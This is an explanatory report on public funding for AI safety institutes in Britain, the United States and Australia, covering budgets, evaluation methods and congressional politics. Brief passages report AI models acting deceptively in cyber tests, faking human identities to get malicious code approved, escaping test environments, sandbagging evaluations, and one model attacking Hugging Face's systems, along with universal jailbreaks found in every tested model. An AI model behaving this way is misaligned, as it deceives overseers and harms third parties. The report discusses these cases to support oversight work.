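# Government funding for AI safety programmes and the evidence that they work

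## What is a government AI safety programme, and what would show that it works?

A government AI safety programme is publicly funded work meant to reduce harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The harm might be a cyberattack that a criminal could not have carried out without AI, a biological weapon, or damage from an AI system doing things nobody asked it to do. Britain set up a state institute for this purpose in 2023, and the United States soon followed.

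The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also do safety research and testing. Much of the difficulty in judging a public programme is therefore separating its effect from what the companies would have done anyway.

### Four kinds of programme

Model-testing institutes examine AI models, often before the public can use them. The leading example is Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its staff give models tasks, such as breaking into a computer network, to find out what they can do. They also deliberately try to make models misbehave, which is called red-teaming. Adam Beaumont, then AISI's director, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) that the institute had tested more than 30 models. The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI),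 part of the Commerce Department, which reported in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often give CAISI versions of a model with the safeguards weakened or removed, so that testers can see what the underlying model can do.

Research grants pay scientists outside government. AISI's Alignment Project funds work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to reliably do what people intend. In February 2026 it awarded its first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The fund holds £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

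Standards work produces shared methods, so that two laboratories measuring the same property of a model get comparable results. In the United States, this is the job of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose work ranges from atomic clocks to data encryption (The National, *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name*, 2026). NIST runs a consortium of companies, universities and other bodies that works on AI measurement. The consortium had about 280 members by May 2026, when NIST removed "safety" from the consortium's name and gave it six task groups, on subjects from evaluation methods to chemical and biological security (FedScoop, *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*).

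Programmes to protect society strengthen whatever an AI model might help someone attack, rather than changing the model itself. In *AI cyber threats*, two British ministers, Kendall and Jarvis (2026), warned business leaders that new models can increasingly find software weaknesses, which used to take rare expertise. They pointed large firms to a government code of practice and small ones to a toolkit from the National Cyber Security Centre, the state's cyber-defence agency. These programmes also include biological defences, such as checks on who is ordering synthetic DNA. Such defences still help when the dangerous model comes from a foreign company or is free for anyone to download, cases where a testing institute has little influence.

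### Why governments pay

The economic case for government funding is that safety research is a public good, meaning that it benefits people who did not pay for it. Suppose a piece of research costs £10 million and would be worth £4 million to each of five AI developers. Together they would gain £20 million, so the research is worth doing. But a developer that paid for it alone would lose £6 million while its four competitors got the results for free, so all five may wait for someone else to pay.

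In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that companies probably do too little exploratory AI safety research, because its upfront costs are high and its results spread easily. Trout notes that economists justify public research grants in general on the same grounds. Trout works for an AI insurance company and argues for compulsory insurance as a further remedy, but still calls public grants essential.

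Trout expects companies to neglect safety work mainly where the danger is rare and catastrophic, since preventing a disaster that may never come wins few customers. But companies have good reason to stop their models inventing facts, because customers dislike it and the firm that solves the problem will sell more. They have also put great effort into refining the standard method of training models on human feedback. As evidence of neglect, Trout cites press reports of rushed danger tests, OpenAI's decision to disband its team on controlling future superhuman systems, and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority. This evidence is suggestive, but a survey of opinion cannot measure a shortfall in spending. Even if there is a shortfall, a particular grant may not fill it, because the money may go to work a company was about to do anyway.

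Governments also want knowledge that does not come from AI companies, because a minister deciding whether to regulate a company would otherwise have to rely on that company's account of its own product. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the institute's founding document, says that developers' safety research follows no common standard of quality, and that some national security tests need secret knowledge that only a state has.

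In August 2026, for example, AISI disclosed that two leading models had taken deceptive actions during its cybersecurity tests. One AI agent had made up online identities to pose as a human and get malicious code approved. The Indian Express also lists disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, from the same few weeks, that their own models had got out of test environments. The companies were therefore reporting problems too, but AISI gave the state a source that had no product to sell.

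### Following one flaw from the test to the harm

HM Treasury's *Magenta Book* (2026), the British government's manual on evaluation, sets out most of the terms evaluators use to judge public programmes. Inputs are the money and staff that go into a programme, and outputs are what it produces. Outcomes are the changes that follow. Impact, in the strict sense, is the part of those changes that the programme caused, though the manual's own diagram also uses the word more loosely for any long-term result. Each step from one stage to the next depends on an assumption that may be false.

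A completed AISI test of a new model is an output and easy to count, as are the share of leading models tested and how long before release the tests took place. But AISI needs developers to agree to give it access, and the agreement can fail. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from AISI until US agencies had looked at them. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, but Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reported that Anthropic had not supplied its Claude Mythos 5.1. The number of models tested can therefore keep rising while the most important model goes untested. Sometimes outsiders cannot count the tests at all. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and FedScoop found no public record of what the NIST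 consortium had accomplished in its first two years.

Next, the testers have to find the flaw. A common one is a universal jailbreak, a general trick for getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. The number of flaws, their seriousness and the time taken to find them are also outputs. The test itself may be unreliable, because a model may "sandbag", or perform below its true ability while under test. AISI has been working on ways to detect this. Even without sandbagging, a high count of flaws is hard to interpret. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, so finding another is not surprising, and the developer may already have known about it.

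If the developer then fixes the flaw, that is the first outcome, because something outside the institute has changed. Testers can measure it by repeating the attack after the repair and trying variations on it, which a narrow fix may not stop. The developer may also decide that a fix isn't worth the delay, since CAISI describes the product improvements it hopes for as voluntary.

There is some evidence of change at this stage. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a release from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, reports that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. This is a good outcome, but it is much less clear whether AISI brought it about. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices,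 UK’s AISI finds* quotes the institute's own view that differences in how well models resist attack usually result from how much effort the company has put in. AISI's reports may have prompted some of that effort, but the 40-fold figure cannot show how much.

The last step is for fewer people to come to harm. One could count frauds, break-ins or poisonings in which AI played a part, but the worst harms have fortunately not happened, so there is nothing to count. Even a perfect repair to one model may not reduce harm, because the attacker can switch to another. The AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Fixing a flaw in one company's product may therefore protect people for several months at most.

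A programme can do fairly well at every stage and still have only a modest effect, because the weaknesses multiply. If each of the four links held 70% of the time when the one before it held, the whole chain would hold about 24% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.24). These figures are invented for illustration.

### What would have happened otherwise

A rise or fall in harm after a programme begins does not show whether the programme works, because harm might have changed without it. The programme's impact is the harm that occurs with it minus the harm that would have occurred without it (the counterfactual). Suppose AI-assisted attacks rise from 100 a year to 300 after a programme begins, but would have risen to 400 without it. The programme has prevented 100 attacks a year, although a before-and-after comparison would show attacks tripling and make it look like a failure.

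ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reported that the National Cyber Security Centre was notified of more AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. The rise is worrying, but it is almost no evidence of whether British programmes work, because attackers had better tools and some of the increase may come from victims reporting more.

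An impact evaluation estimates a programme's effect by comparing its results with a counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the programme. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so evaluators usually estimate it from a similar group that the programme did not reach. The most reliable way to get such a group is a randomised trial, which chooses at random who receives the programme. With enough participants, the two groups should be similar in everything else, so a clear difference in their results can probably be attributed to the programme.

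This is almost impossible for a testing institute, because there are only a handful of leading developers, they learn from one another, and both the models and the tests change every few months. HM Treasury lists nearly all of these conditions (small samples, a programme that keeps adapting, no equivalent comparison group) among those that make experiments less feasible. Research grants are not much easier to evaluate. DSIT (2025), then AISI's parent department, lists the obstacles in its evaluation strategy: funders pick the most promising proposals, which leaves no fair comparison; benefits can take decades; and discoveries build on one another, so credit is hard to assign. DSIT still expects to spend about 1 to 10% of a programme's budget on evaluation.

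Cyber defence programmes are easier to evaluate. If 4,000 small firms asked for help with their security and the government could afford to help only 2,000, it could choose them by lot and compare break-ins at the two groups of firms a year later. The four kinds of programme should therefore not all have to meet the same test, and the claim that AI policy can't be evaluated is too broad to serve as an excuse.

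Where no comparison group exists, HM Treasury recommends theory-based evaluation, which checks each link in the chain against evidence and tries to rule out other explanations. For our flaw, an evaluator would want dated records showing whether the developer knew about the problem before AISI reported it, how soon the repair followed, and whether similar flaws that AISI had not reported stayed open for longer. This evidence seldom produces a single number, but it could make it more or less believable that AISI's report led to the repair. Occasionally the cause is plain without such checks, as in HM Treasury's example of a village where households spend less time fetching water after a new supply is installed. Few cases in AI safety are that simple, because the developer is nearly always working on the same problem.

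### Three questions that people confuse

People arguing about funding often conflate three questions: whether the risk is real, whether the safety measure works, and whether the public programme causes anyone to use the measure who would not have used it otherwise.

A letter from AISI, which Prime Minister Andy Burnham cited to a parliamentary committee in November 2026, addresses whether the risk is real and whether safety measures work, but not whether AISI's spending changes what developers or governments do. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, AISI was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. It added that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Concluding from these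 statements that Britain should spend more on AISI requires the further premise that its spending influences developers or governments.

The answers can vary independently. Even if a danger is grave and the safeguard excellent, a programme adds nothing if every company was going to install the safeguard anyway. A programme may also persuade the whole industry to adopt a useless measure, which greatly changes what companies do but doesn't reduce harm. The answers also require different evidence. Technical experiments can show whether a safeguard stops an attack, but only a comparison with what would have happened without the programme can show that a public body got it installed.

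Testing institutes complicate this a little, because part of their job is to find out whether the risk is real. The AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. Its work could therefore also be useful if a minister reads its test results and decides differently, even if no developer fixes anything. The outcome to look for is a changed decision, but it is still hard to establish what the minister would have decided without the results. For example, Burnham used AISI's letter in calling for an international agreement on AI, but had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier and might have made the same call without the letter.

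## How much public money goes to AI safety?

Governments spend at most tens of millions of pounds or dollars a year on their AI testing institutes, much less than they spend on promoting AI. Britain's AISI is the world's best-funded agency for testing advanced models, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. In spending plans published in October 2025, DSIT (2025) set AISI's budget at £60 million for the financial year 2026/27, down from £66 million the year before. A year later, HM Treasury promised it another £120 million (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

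In the United States, Congress provided $55 million for NIST's AI research in fiscal year 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026). MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal* reported that up to $10 million of this was for CAISI. CAISI also had a federal loan. IFP, a think tank that wants a much larger budget for the centre, counts the loan as a further $5 million for that year.

Australia announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2025. *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, an opinion article in Pearls and Irritations, puts the institute's funding at A$30 million over four years.

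Britain also funds research through AISI grants. The £27 million Alignment Project is the larger scheme, and Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a smaller one worth £5 million. The table converts pounds to dollars at about $1.34 to the pound, the rate in CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*.

| Body or scheme | Period | Amount | Kind of figure | Source |
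|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AISI | April 2025 to March 2026 | £66m (about $88m) | One-year allocation | DSIT |
| UK: AISI | April 2026 to March 2027 | £60m (about $80m), plus any share of the extra £120m | Plan | DSIT; HM Treasury |
| UK: Alignment Project | Whole fund | £27m, including £5.6m from OpenAI | Total, partly private money | UK government |
| UK: AISI Challenge Fund | Whole scheme | £5m | Total | Government Technology |
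| US: CAISI | October 2025 to September 2026 | Up to $10m, or about $15m with the loan | Ceiling set by Congress, plus a loan | MeriTalk; IFP |
| US: all NIST AI research, including CAISI | October 2025 to September 2026 | $55m | Sum provided by Congress | MeriTalk |
| Australia: AI Safety Institute | Average year | A$7.5m (about US$5m) | Four-year total divided by four | Pearls and Irritations |

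These rows leave out public bodies working on AI safety in the EU, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India and China, so their sum is not a world total. It would also count some money twice, because NIST's $55 million includes CAISI, and some of the British grant money may come out of AISI's own budget.

### Why CAISI has three budgets

Different sources give CAISI's budget as $10 million, $11 million or $15 million, and there is a basis for each number.

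The $10 million figure comes from the explanatory statement that Congress attached to its 2026 spending law. According to Federal Budget IQ, the statement provides "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and "up to" $10 million of that for CAISI. The $10 million is therefore a maximum, and NIST could have spent, for example, only $6 million on CAISI and still complied. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported simply that CAISI received $10 million, the same as in each of the two previous years.

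That may well be right, but the $10 million is not a record of spending. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), by NIST's budget director and its head of policy, showed that the executive branch was still reviewing the agency's 2026 spending plan in mid-June, more than eight months into the fiscal year.

IFP's $15 million figure includes half of a $10 million loan that covered only fiscal years 2025 and 2026. The loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology upgrades at federal agencies. It is fair to include the loan when asking what CAISI could afford in 2026, but it isn't regular income. The extra $5 million a year ended in September 2026 unless CAISI got another loan.

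CAISI may also have to repay much of it. The fund's managers set a minimum repayment of 50% for new projects in February 2024 and began to favour full repayment in May 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026). If those terms apply to CAISI, it owes between $5 million and $10 million, or up to a year's appropriation.

The $11 million is the starting point for the government's 2027 budget request. Gates and Szakal describe a plan to raise CAISI "from $11.0 M to $28.0 M". They do not explain why the starting point is $1 million more than Congress provided. The $11 million could include overheads that NIST pays from elsewhere in its budget, but that is a guess. IFP puts the same request at $27 million, with an $11 million base and a $16 million expansion.

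CAISI does not have the money in either version. Fiscal year 2027 began on 1 October 2026, and six weeks later the bill to fund the Commerce Department was still a committee draft in the Senate (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026).

Several larger figures are proposals or estimates of what CAISI should have, though headlines can easily make them look like its budget. A House bill would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI, but an authorisation only permits spending and doesn't provide any money. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, said at a hearing of the House science committee that the real need was closer to $100 million, FedScoop reported. IFP estimates that it would cost $84 million a year to do everything the Trump administration's AI Action Plan assigns to CAISI, and $26 million to run a minimal version.

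$10 million is the best figure for comparing what legislatures have chosen to provide, but $15 million is better for comparing what the institutes are able to do. The $5 million difference matters a lot to an organisation of this size. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so $5 million would pay for about 14 of them for a year.

### Why £240 million was a cut

AISI's £66 million was a one-year allocation for 2025/26, which DSIT (2025) published in April 2025. Two months later the government announced its Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets several years ahead. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* (2025) reported that AISI would get £240 million.

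The £240 million amounted to a 9% cut in AISI's annual funding, although it looked like a large increase. DSIT's plans from October 2025 gave AISI £60 million in each of the four years from 2026/27 to 2029/30, so the total did not include the £66 million it already had. A footnote describes the planned money as enough "to maintain current operations". With inflation at 2% a year, the last £60 million would buy what £56.5 million buys in 2026/27. DSIT's total research budget was due to grow faster than inflation over the same period.

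Mint's article reports a total of £240 million for AISI, an annual budget of "about £66 million", and $10 million a year for the American centre. Dividing the £240 million by four to get an annual figure puts Britain's spending at about eight times that of the United States. The ratio would be 32 if the £240 million were mistaken for one year's money.

HM Treasury did not say how many years the extra £120 million announced in October 2026 covers. The same announcement gives a different body, the AI Economics Institute, £23 million "over the next three years". If AISI's money also runs for three years, from April 2027 to March 2030, it adds £40 million a year and brings the annual budget to £100 million. If AISI starts spending it in 2026/27 and spreads it over four years, the annual budget is £90 million. In both cases AISI would have £360 million over the four years to March 2030, 50% more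 than originally planned. The Spending Review therefore cut AISI's budget slightly, and the autumn 2026 Budget probably raised it a lot.

All of these figures are planned spending. DSIT calls its figures "a guide" and says that it may move money between years or away from work that is not delivering results. Actual spending is harder to determine. DSIT (2026) puts AI under the same heading as broadband and the communications regulator when it explains its budget to Parliament, so the total for that heading does not show how much AISI spent.

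### Security money and safety money

AISI's £120 million was about a fifth of the $800 million (about £600 million) announced. CNA called the full amount "AI security funding" in its headline, but the spending it lists includes £18 million for a chip design academy, £15 million for a prize for using AI to solve public problems, and £30 million to help regional mayors with local AI work.

The technology industry's trade association gives a narrower count. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) puts the security part of the package at £415 million:

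- £165 million for a biosecurity initiative
- £120 million for AISI
- £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure
- £60 million for a "cyber shield" that will use AI agents to improve the country's defences.

How much of this money counts as AI safety funding is debatable. Defences against cyberattacks and biological weapons can count, but most of these projects use AI against threats that predate it. The biosecurity money includes £65 million for disease surveillance and medicines against dangerous pathogens, which Britain would want even if AI did not exist. The cyber shield includes a £25 million fund to support British firms, which is partly industrial policy. The total ranges from £120 million for AISI alone to £415 million for everything, so a quoted figure is unclear without a list of the projects it includes.

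Even the £415 million omits one clear AI safety project. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents in which AI agents go rogue. It also lists £154 million to strengthen cyber defences, but this may overlap with the £130 million for the cyber shield and the infrastructure centre, so adding it to techUK's total could count some of the money twice.

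The sums also changed within weeks. In October, HM Treasury announced £60 million for buying AI research and development from British companies, but techUK's summary after the Budget listed £80 million.

Some of the biggest numbers in such announcements are ceilings. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the new biosecurity laboratory "up to" £200 million in credits for using their models. The government's Sovereign AI Unit, which invests in British AI companies, has "up to" £500 million in backing, according to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* progress report. The ceiling on AISI's Challenge Fund is more informative because it applies to each project. The fund's £5 million can pay for 25 projects at the maximum grant of £200,000, or more if the grants are smaller.

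### How far ahead is Britain?

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, which matches AISI's £66 million ($88 million) divided by CAISI's $15 million. Leaving the loan out of CAISI's figure raises the ratio to almost nine. If all of NIST's AI research is counted, on the grounds that standards and measurement are safety work too, Britain spends only about 1.6 times as much. That comparison favours the United States because it leaves out similar British work at universities and the national measurement laboratories. Six to nine times is the fairer range for the two testing institutes.

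Transformer also reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. The staffing gap is therefore probably smaller than the funding gap, which would make sense if AISI spends a larger share of its budget on grants and computing.

IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending as a share of the government's budget. This looks too high. British public spending is roughly £1.3 trillion a year and US federal spending roughly $7 trillion, so the US equivalent of £66 million is about $350 million. IFP may have used a narrower measure of British public spending. Even $350 million would be more than 20 times what CAISI had in 2026.

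The Australian article says that AISI gets 16 times as much funding as Australia's institute. The article argues for a budget of up to A$100 million a year, but its comparison is sound because both totals, £240 million for AISI and A$30 million for Australia's institute, cover four years.

### Compared with other spending on AI

The clearest comparison between spending on AI safety and spending to promote AI comes from Britain, where two budgets cover the same four years. UKRI, the country's main public funder of research, has committed £1.6 billion directly to AI from 2026 to 2030. AISI's original £240 million is about a seventh of that. The extra £120 million would raise this to more than a fifth, if AISI spends all of it by 2030. Some of the research UKRI funds may also make AI safer, since its priorities include AI whose decisions people can explain and systems that keep a human involved.

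AISI's £240 million also came out of a £2 billion settlement for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, according to Civil Service World. AISI's share was 12%, and much of the rest was for computing power, support for British AI companies and training. Adding this £2 billion to UKRI's £1.6 billion to get a total for promoting AI could count some projects twice.

At least one programme to spread AI is smaller than AISI. In 2025/26 DSIT received £42 million to test ways of using AI in public services, compared with AISI's £66 million. AISI's £240 million is 0.4% of the £58.5 billion that DSIT plans to spend on research and development over the four years.

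The American gap is wider, though harder to measure. In July 2026 the White House pledged $5 billion for the use of AI in government-backed science (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). That is 500 times CAISI's $10 million appropriation for a single year, but the pledge may cover many years. Even if the government spent the $5 billion over ten years, it would spend an average of 50 times CAISI's appropriation each year.

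Private spending is far larger. CNA reported that Anthropic had more than $12 billion in operating expenses in 2025, about 136 times AISI's budget for 2025/26 and 800 times CAISI's 2026 funding, including its loan. Some of Anthropic's money went on safety research, so these ratios do not compare safety spending with spending on more powerful models. But they give an idea of how hard it is for a public institute to hire the same researchers or buy the same computing power.

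Private donors also pay for part of some public programmes. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the Alignment Project's funding, so at most £21.4 million of it is public money. The British biosecurity laboratory is getting £200 million in model credits, more than the £165 million the government is putting into the whole initiative, but the companies set the price of their own credits, and providing them probably costs less than that.

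In the United States, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, supports a bill to create a foundation through which companies and charities could pay for some of NIST's work, such as fellowships for outside experts. CAISI, the AI centre within NIST, would still depend on Congress for its core budget.

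## How does the United States decide, and why has its testing centre stayed small?

Congress decides how much money CAISI gets. An authorisation only permits spending, and the money comes from an appropriation, a separate law that Congress is supposed to pass every year.

Appropriation laws allocate money to large accounts. CAISI's money comes from the main research account of its parent agency, NIST. That account received $1,249.2 million in fiscal year 2026. In a document accompanying the law, the appropriations committees describe how they want the agency to divide the account. This guidance, known as report language or an explanatory statement, usually has no legal force, but agencies tend to follow it because the same committees write their budget the next year. CAISI's "up to $10 million" for 2026 comes from such a document.

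Congress has never specifically authorised CAISI. The Commerce Department created it and can rename it, reorganise it or change its duties without asking Congress.

The yearly budget cycle starts with the president's request, which is only a proposal. The House and Senate appropriations committees then write their own versions and have to agree on one. If they don't finish by 1 October, when the fiscal year begins, Congress can pass a stopgap law called a continuing resolution, which mostly keeps agencies at the previous year's funding level.

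The federal budget process is slow for a technology that changes every few months. According to Gates and Szakal, in June 2026 NIST was still waiting for approval of its fiscal 2026 spending plan while Congress worked on the 2027 budget and officials began to prepare the 2028 one. IFP points out that the administration wrote its 2027 request before the release of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the two models that made AI hacking a pressing concern in Washington. The first regular request that can reflect them is for fiscal 2028, which begins in October 2027.

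### Three years at $10 million

CAISI has had $10 million a year since fiscal year 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. In March 2024 NIST, under the Biden administration, asked for an extra $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FY26 NIST Funding Coalition Letter* (2026). The request covered all of NIST's AI work, so it isn't clear how much the institute would have received.

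Congress never passed a regular spending law for fiscal year 2025. In March 2025 it passed a stopgap that extended the 2024 arrangements through the rest of the fiscal year, so the extra $47.7 million was left out without anyone having to vote against it. Congress did pass a regular law for 2026, more than three months late, and it kept CAISI's funding at up to $10 million.

For 2027 the Trump administration asked to increase CAISI's funding from $11 million to either $27 million or $28 million, depending on the source. According to *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing for a hearing on the request, NIST's AI work would get an additional $17 million, with $16.053 million for CAISI and $0.947 million for adjustments to existing costs. The $27 million figure probably comes from adding only CAISI's share to its $11 million base, and the $28 million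 figure from adding the full increase.

The money would support 34 new posts. At IFP's figure of $350,000 per technical employee, the posts would cost about $12 million, leaving $4 million for computing and everything else.

The same request would have cut NIST's total from $1,847.1 million to $853.9 million. Quantum research would have lost $28 million and biotechnology $19 million, and a $175 million programme that advises small manufacturers would have closed. CAISI was one of very few things at NIST that the administration wanted to expand. The administration's stated reasons were mostly about competition with other countries: faster innovation, foreign adoption of American AI, and American dominance of the market. They also included testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats, and studying Chinese models.

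### The bill for $20 million and the amendment for $100 million

While the appropriators worked on 2027 funding, the House science committee considered the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would give CAISI a permanent basis in law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The committee approved the bill 29 to 0 in June 2026.

Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, called its funding figure "insufficient" and offered, then withdrew, an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He said it was not yet possible to know how much CAISI needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill's later progress.

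Transformer gives a more specific reason, a House rule that stops bills from authorising more than a ceiling set by the appropriations committee. The ceiling in this case was $20 million. Transformer's sources said the rule blocked the larger amendments before anyone formally introduced them, whereas the House Science Committee's record lists the $100 million amendment as offered and withdrawn. The record is the better authority on whether the amendment was offered, but the ceiling may well be why Obernolte gave way. If so, the withdrawal is weak evidence of whether members thought CAISI deserved $100 million.

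The committee also added to CAISI's work by voice vote, accepting amendments on standards for AI agents, research into explaining how models reach their answers, and the tracking of AI systems that do AI research by themselves. The authorised sum stayed at $20 million.

A month later, on 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gone out of control and attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. At a hearing the next day, Obernolte repeated his $100 million figure and said that the incident "underscores the urgency of CAISI's mission", FedScoop reported. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that CAISI could use more resources.

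The incident is good evidence that the risk is real, but not that a bigger CAISI would have caught the problem or that OpenAI would have acted on a warning. Obernolte made his argument the day after the incident and addressed neither point. The argument led to no funding in the following four months.

### Where the money stood in December 2026

The Senate Appropriations Committee released its draft appropriations for 2027 on 12 November 2026. Its summary of the draft, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST and mentions AI among the fields NIST should support, but gives no figure for CAISI.

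Congress had not enacted a full-year spending law by early December. A stopgap was funding the government at roughly 2026 levels until 11 December. *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Akin, reported that the House had passed three of the twelve annual spending bills and the Senate none. Another stopgap looked likely. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the appropriations committee, expected one lasting until February or March.

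A stopgap can include exceptions, called anomalies, that give particular programmes more than last year's rate. The White House sent Congress a list of anomalies it wanted, including ones for a missile defence system, the Artemis moon programme and a change to the rules on hemp products, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*. Neither CBS News nor Trapnell mentions a request for CAISI, but neither gives the full list.

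If stopgaps last until 31 March 2027, the date the White House suggested, CAISI will have received about $5 million for the first half of the fiscal year, based on a budget of $10 million a year. The requested $28 million would have given it about $14 million. Its federal loan has also run out, so unless it has found another source, a freeze at $10 million leaves it with a third less to spend than the year before.

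### How IFP arrived at $84 million

The most detailed estimate of what CAISI needs is $84 million a year, from IFP. IFP's researchers took the jobs that the administration's AI Action Plan and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had given CAISI and sorted them into four groups. They estimated how many people each group would need after talking to organisations that test AI models and looking at staffing at bodies such as Britain's AISI.

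| Work | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5m |
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6m |
| Monitoring AI progress and running the tests | $13.7m |
| Sharing findings and working with industry and other countries | $10.2m |
| Leadership and support staff, overheads, contracts and computing | about $32m |
| **Total** | **$84m** |

Staff are the main cost. IFP started with a salary of $195,200, near the top of the ordinary federal scale, and multiplied it by 1.8 to cover benefits and other costs, which gives about $350,000 a person. The first four rows add up to $52 million, enough for roughly 150 people at that rate. IFP then added support staff and a 10% margin for overheads, and on top of that 10% for outside contracts and 8% for computing.

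Some of these inputs are debatable. IFP itself says a flat salary is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers. The computing allowance is less than $6 million, which could be far too little if testing the newest models means running many AI agents for days. IFP says CAISI needs "at least" $84 million in its summary but "up to" $84 million in its appendix, so the figure is best read as a rough central estimate.

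The bigger limitation is that the $84 million only estimates the cost of a list of tasks, and would be the same if those tasks did nothing to reduce harm. IFP calls the sum an "exceptional return on investment" and compares it with the price of one F-35 fighter jet. That comparison shows that the United States could easily afford it, but IFP does not estimate the benefit, which is needed to calculate a return. Its smaller, $26 million version of CAISI has the same problem. IFP describes which tasks the smaller centre would have to drop, but not how many flaws would go unfound or how many government decisions would be worse as a result. The tasks are also a political choice, since the AI Action Plan only recommends them.

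Obernolte's $100 million figure has even less public justification. It may be about right, but he said that nobody knew the correct number.

### $663 million for local projects

NIST's 2026 budget also included $663.2 million in earmarks, money that legislators direct to named projects, usually in their own state or district. Earmarks made up 36% of NIST's total and were 66 times CAISI's maximum. The table, based on figures from Gates and Szakal, separates them from the rest of NIST's budget.

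| NIST budget, $ million | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request | 2027 House draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories (including CAISI) | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
| Help for manufacturers | 212.0 | 212.0 | 37.0 | 212.0 |
| Its own buildings | 87.8 | 128.0 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| Earmarks | 0 | 663.2 | 0 | 274.6 |
| **Total** | **1,157.0** | **1,847.1** | **854.0** | **1,299.8** |

The earmarks make NIST's totals very misleading. NIST's total budget rose by $690 million in 2026, but 96% of the increase was earmarks, and the budget for its laboratories fell by $13 million. The consultancy Strategic Partnerships nevertheless presented the 2026 budget as a boost for research on AI, cybersecurity and quantum technology. The administration's request for 2027 would cut the total by 54%, but two-thirds of that reduction comes from removing the earmarks. Without them the cut is 28%, which is still severe.

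The comparison does show that Congress could find hundreds of millions of dollars within NIST's budget when its members wanted to. A legislator can announce a local project at home and take credit for it, whereas the benefits of testing AI models are spread across the country and mostly invisible. The House appropriators' draft for 2027 repeats the pattern, with $274.6 million for earmarks and slightly less for the laboratories than even the president requested.

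But it doesn't show that the earmarks took money from CAISI. Congress dropped earmarks from this part of the budget in 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so NIST had none that year. CAISI got $10 million that year and again in 2026, when earmarks totalled $663 million. If earmarks had been crowding out CAISI, its budget would probably have risen when Congress dropped them. This is a weak test, because the 2025 stopgap froze most funding, but it is better than assuming that money saved on local projects would have gone to AI testing.

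Earmarks are not necessarily waste, either. *University of Maryland*, an entry in the earmark database of the campaign group Citizens Against Government Waste, lists $1.031 million for an AI centre at the university, credited to Representative Ivey. That one grant is a tenth of CAISI's maximum, and some of the centre's research might make AI safer. The weakness is in how legislators choose such projects, since a member can sponsor one centre without comparing its merits with those of others. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's spending watchdog, reviews a random sample of earmarks afterwards, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

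### A director removed and reports withheld

CAISI's budget has been much more stable than its leadership. In June 2025 Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said people had used national security as an excuse for "censorship and regulations", and that the new centre would help American companies innovate while keeping their systems secure. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found that the centre's main jobs stayed about the same: testing models, working on voluntary standards and acting as the industry's point of contact.

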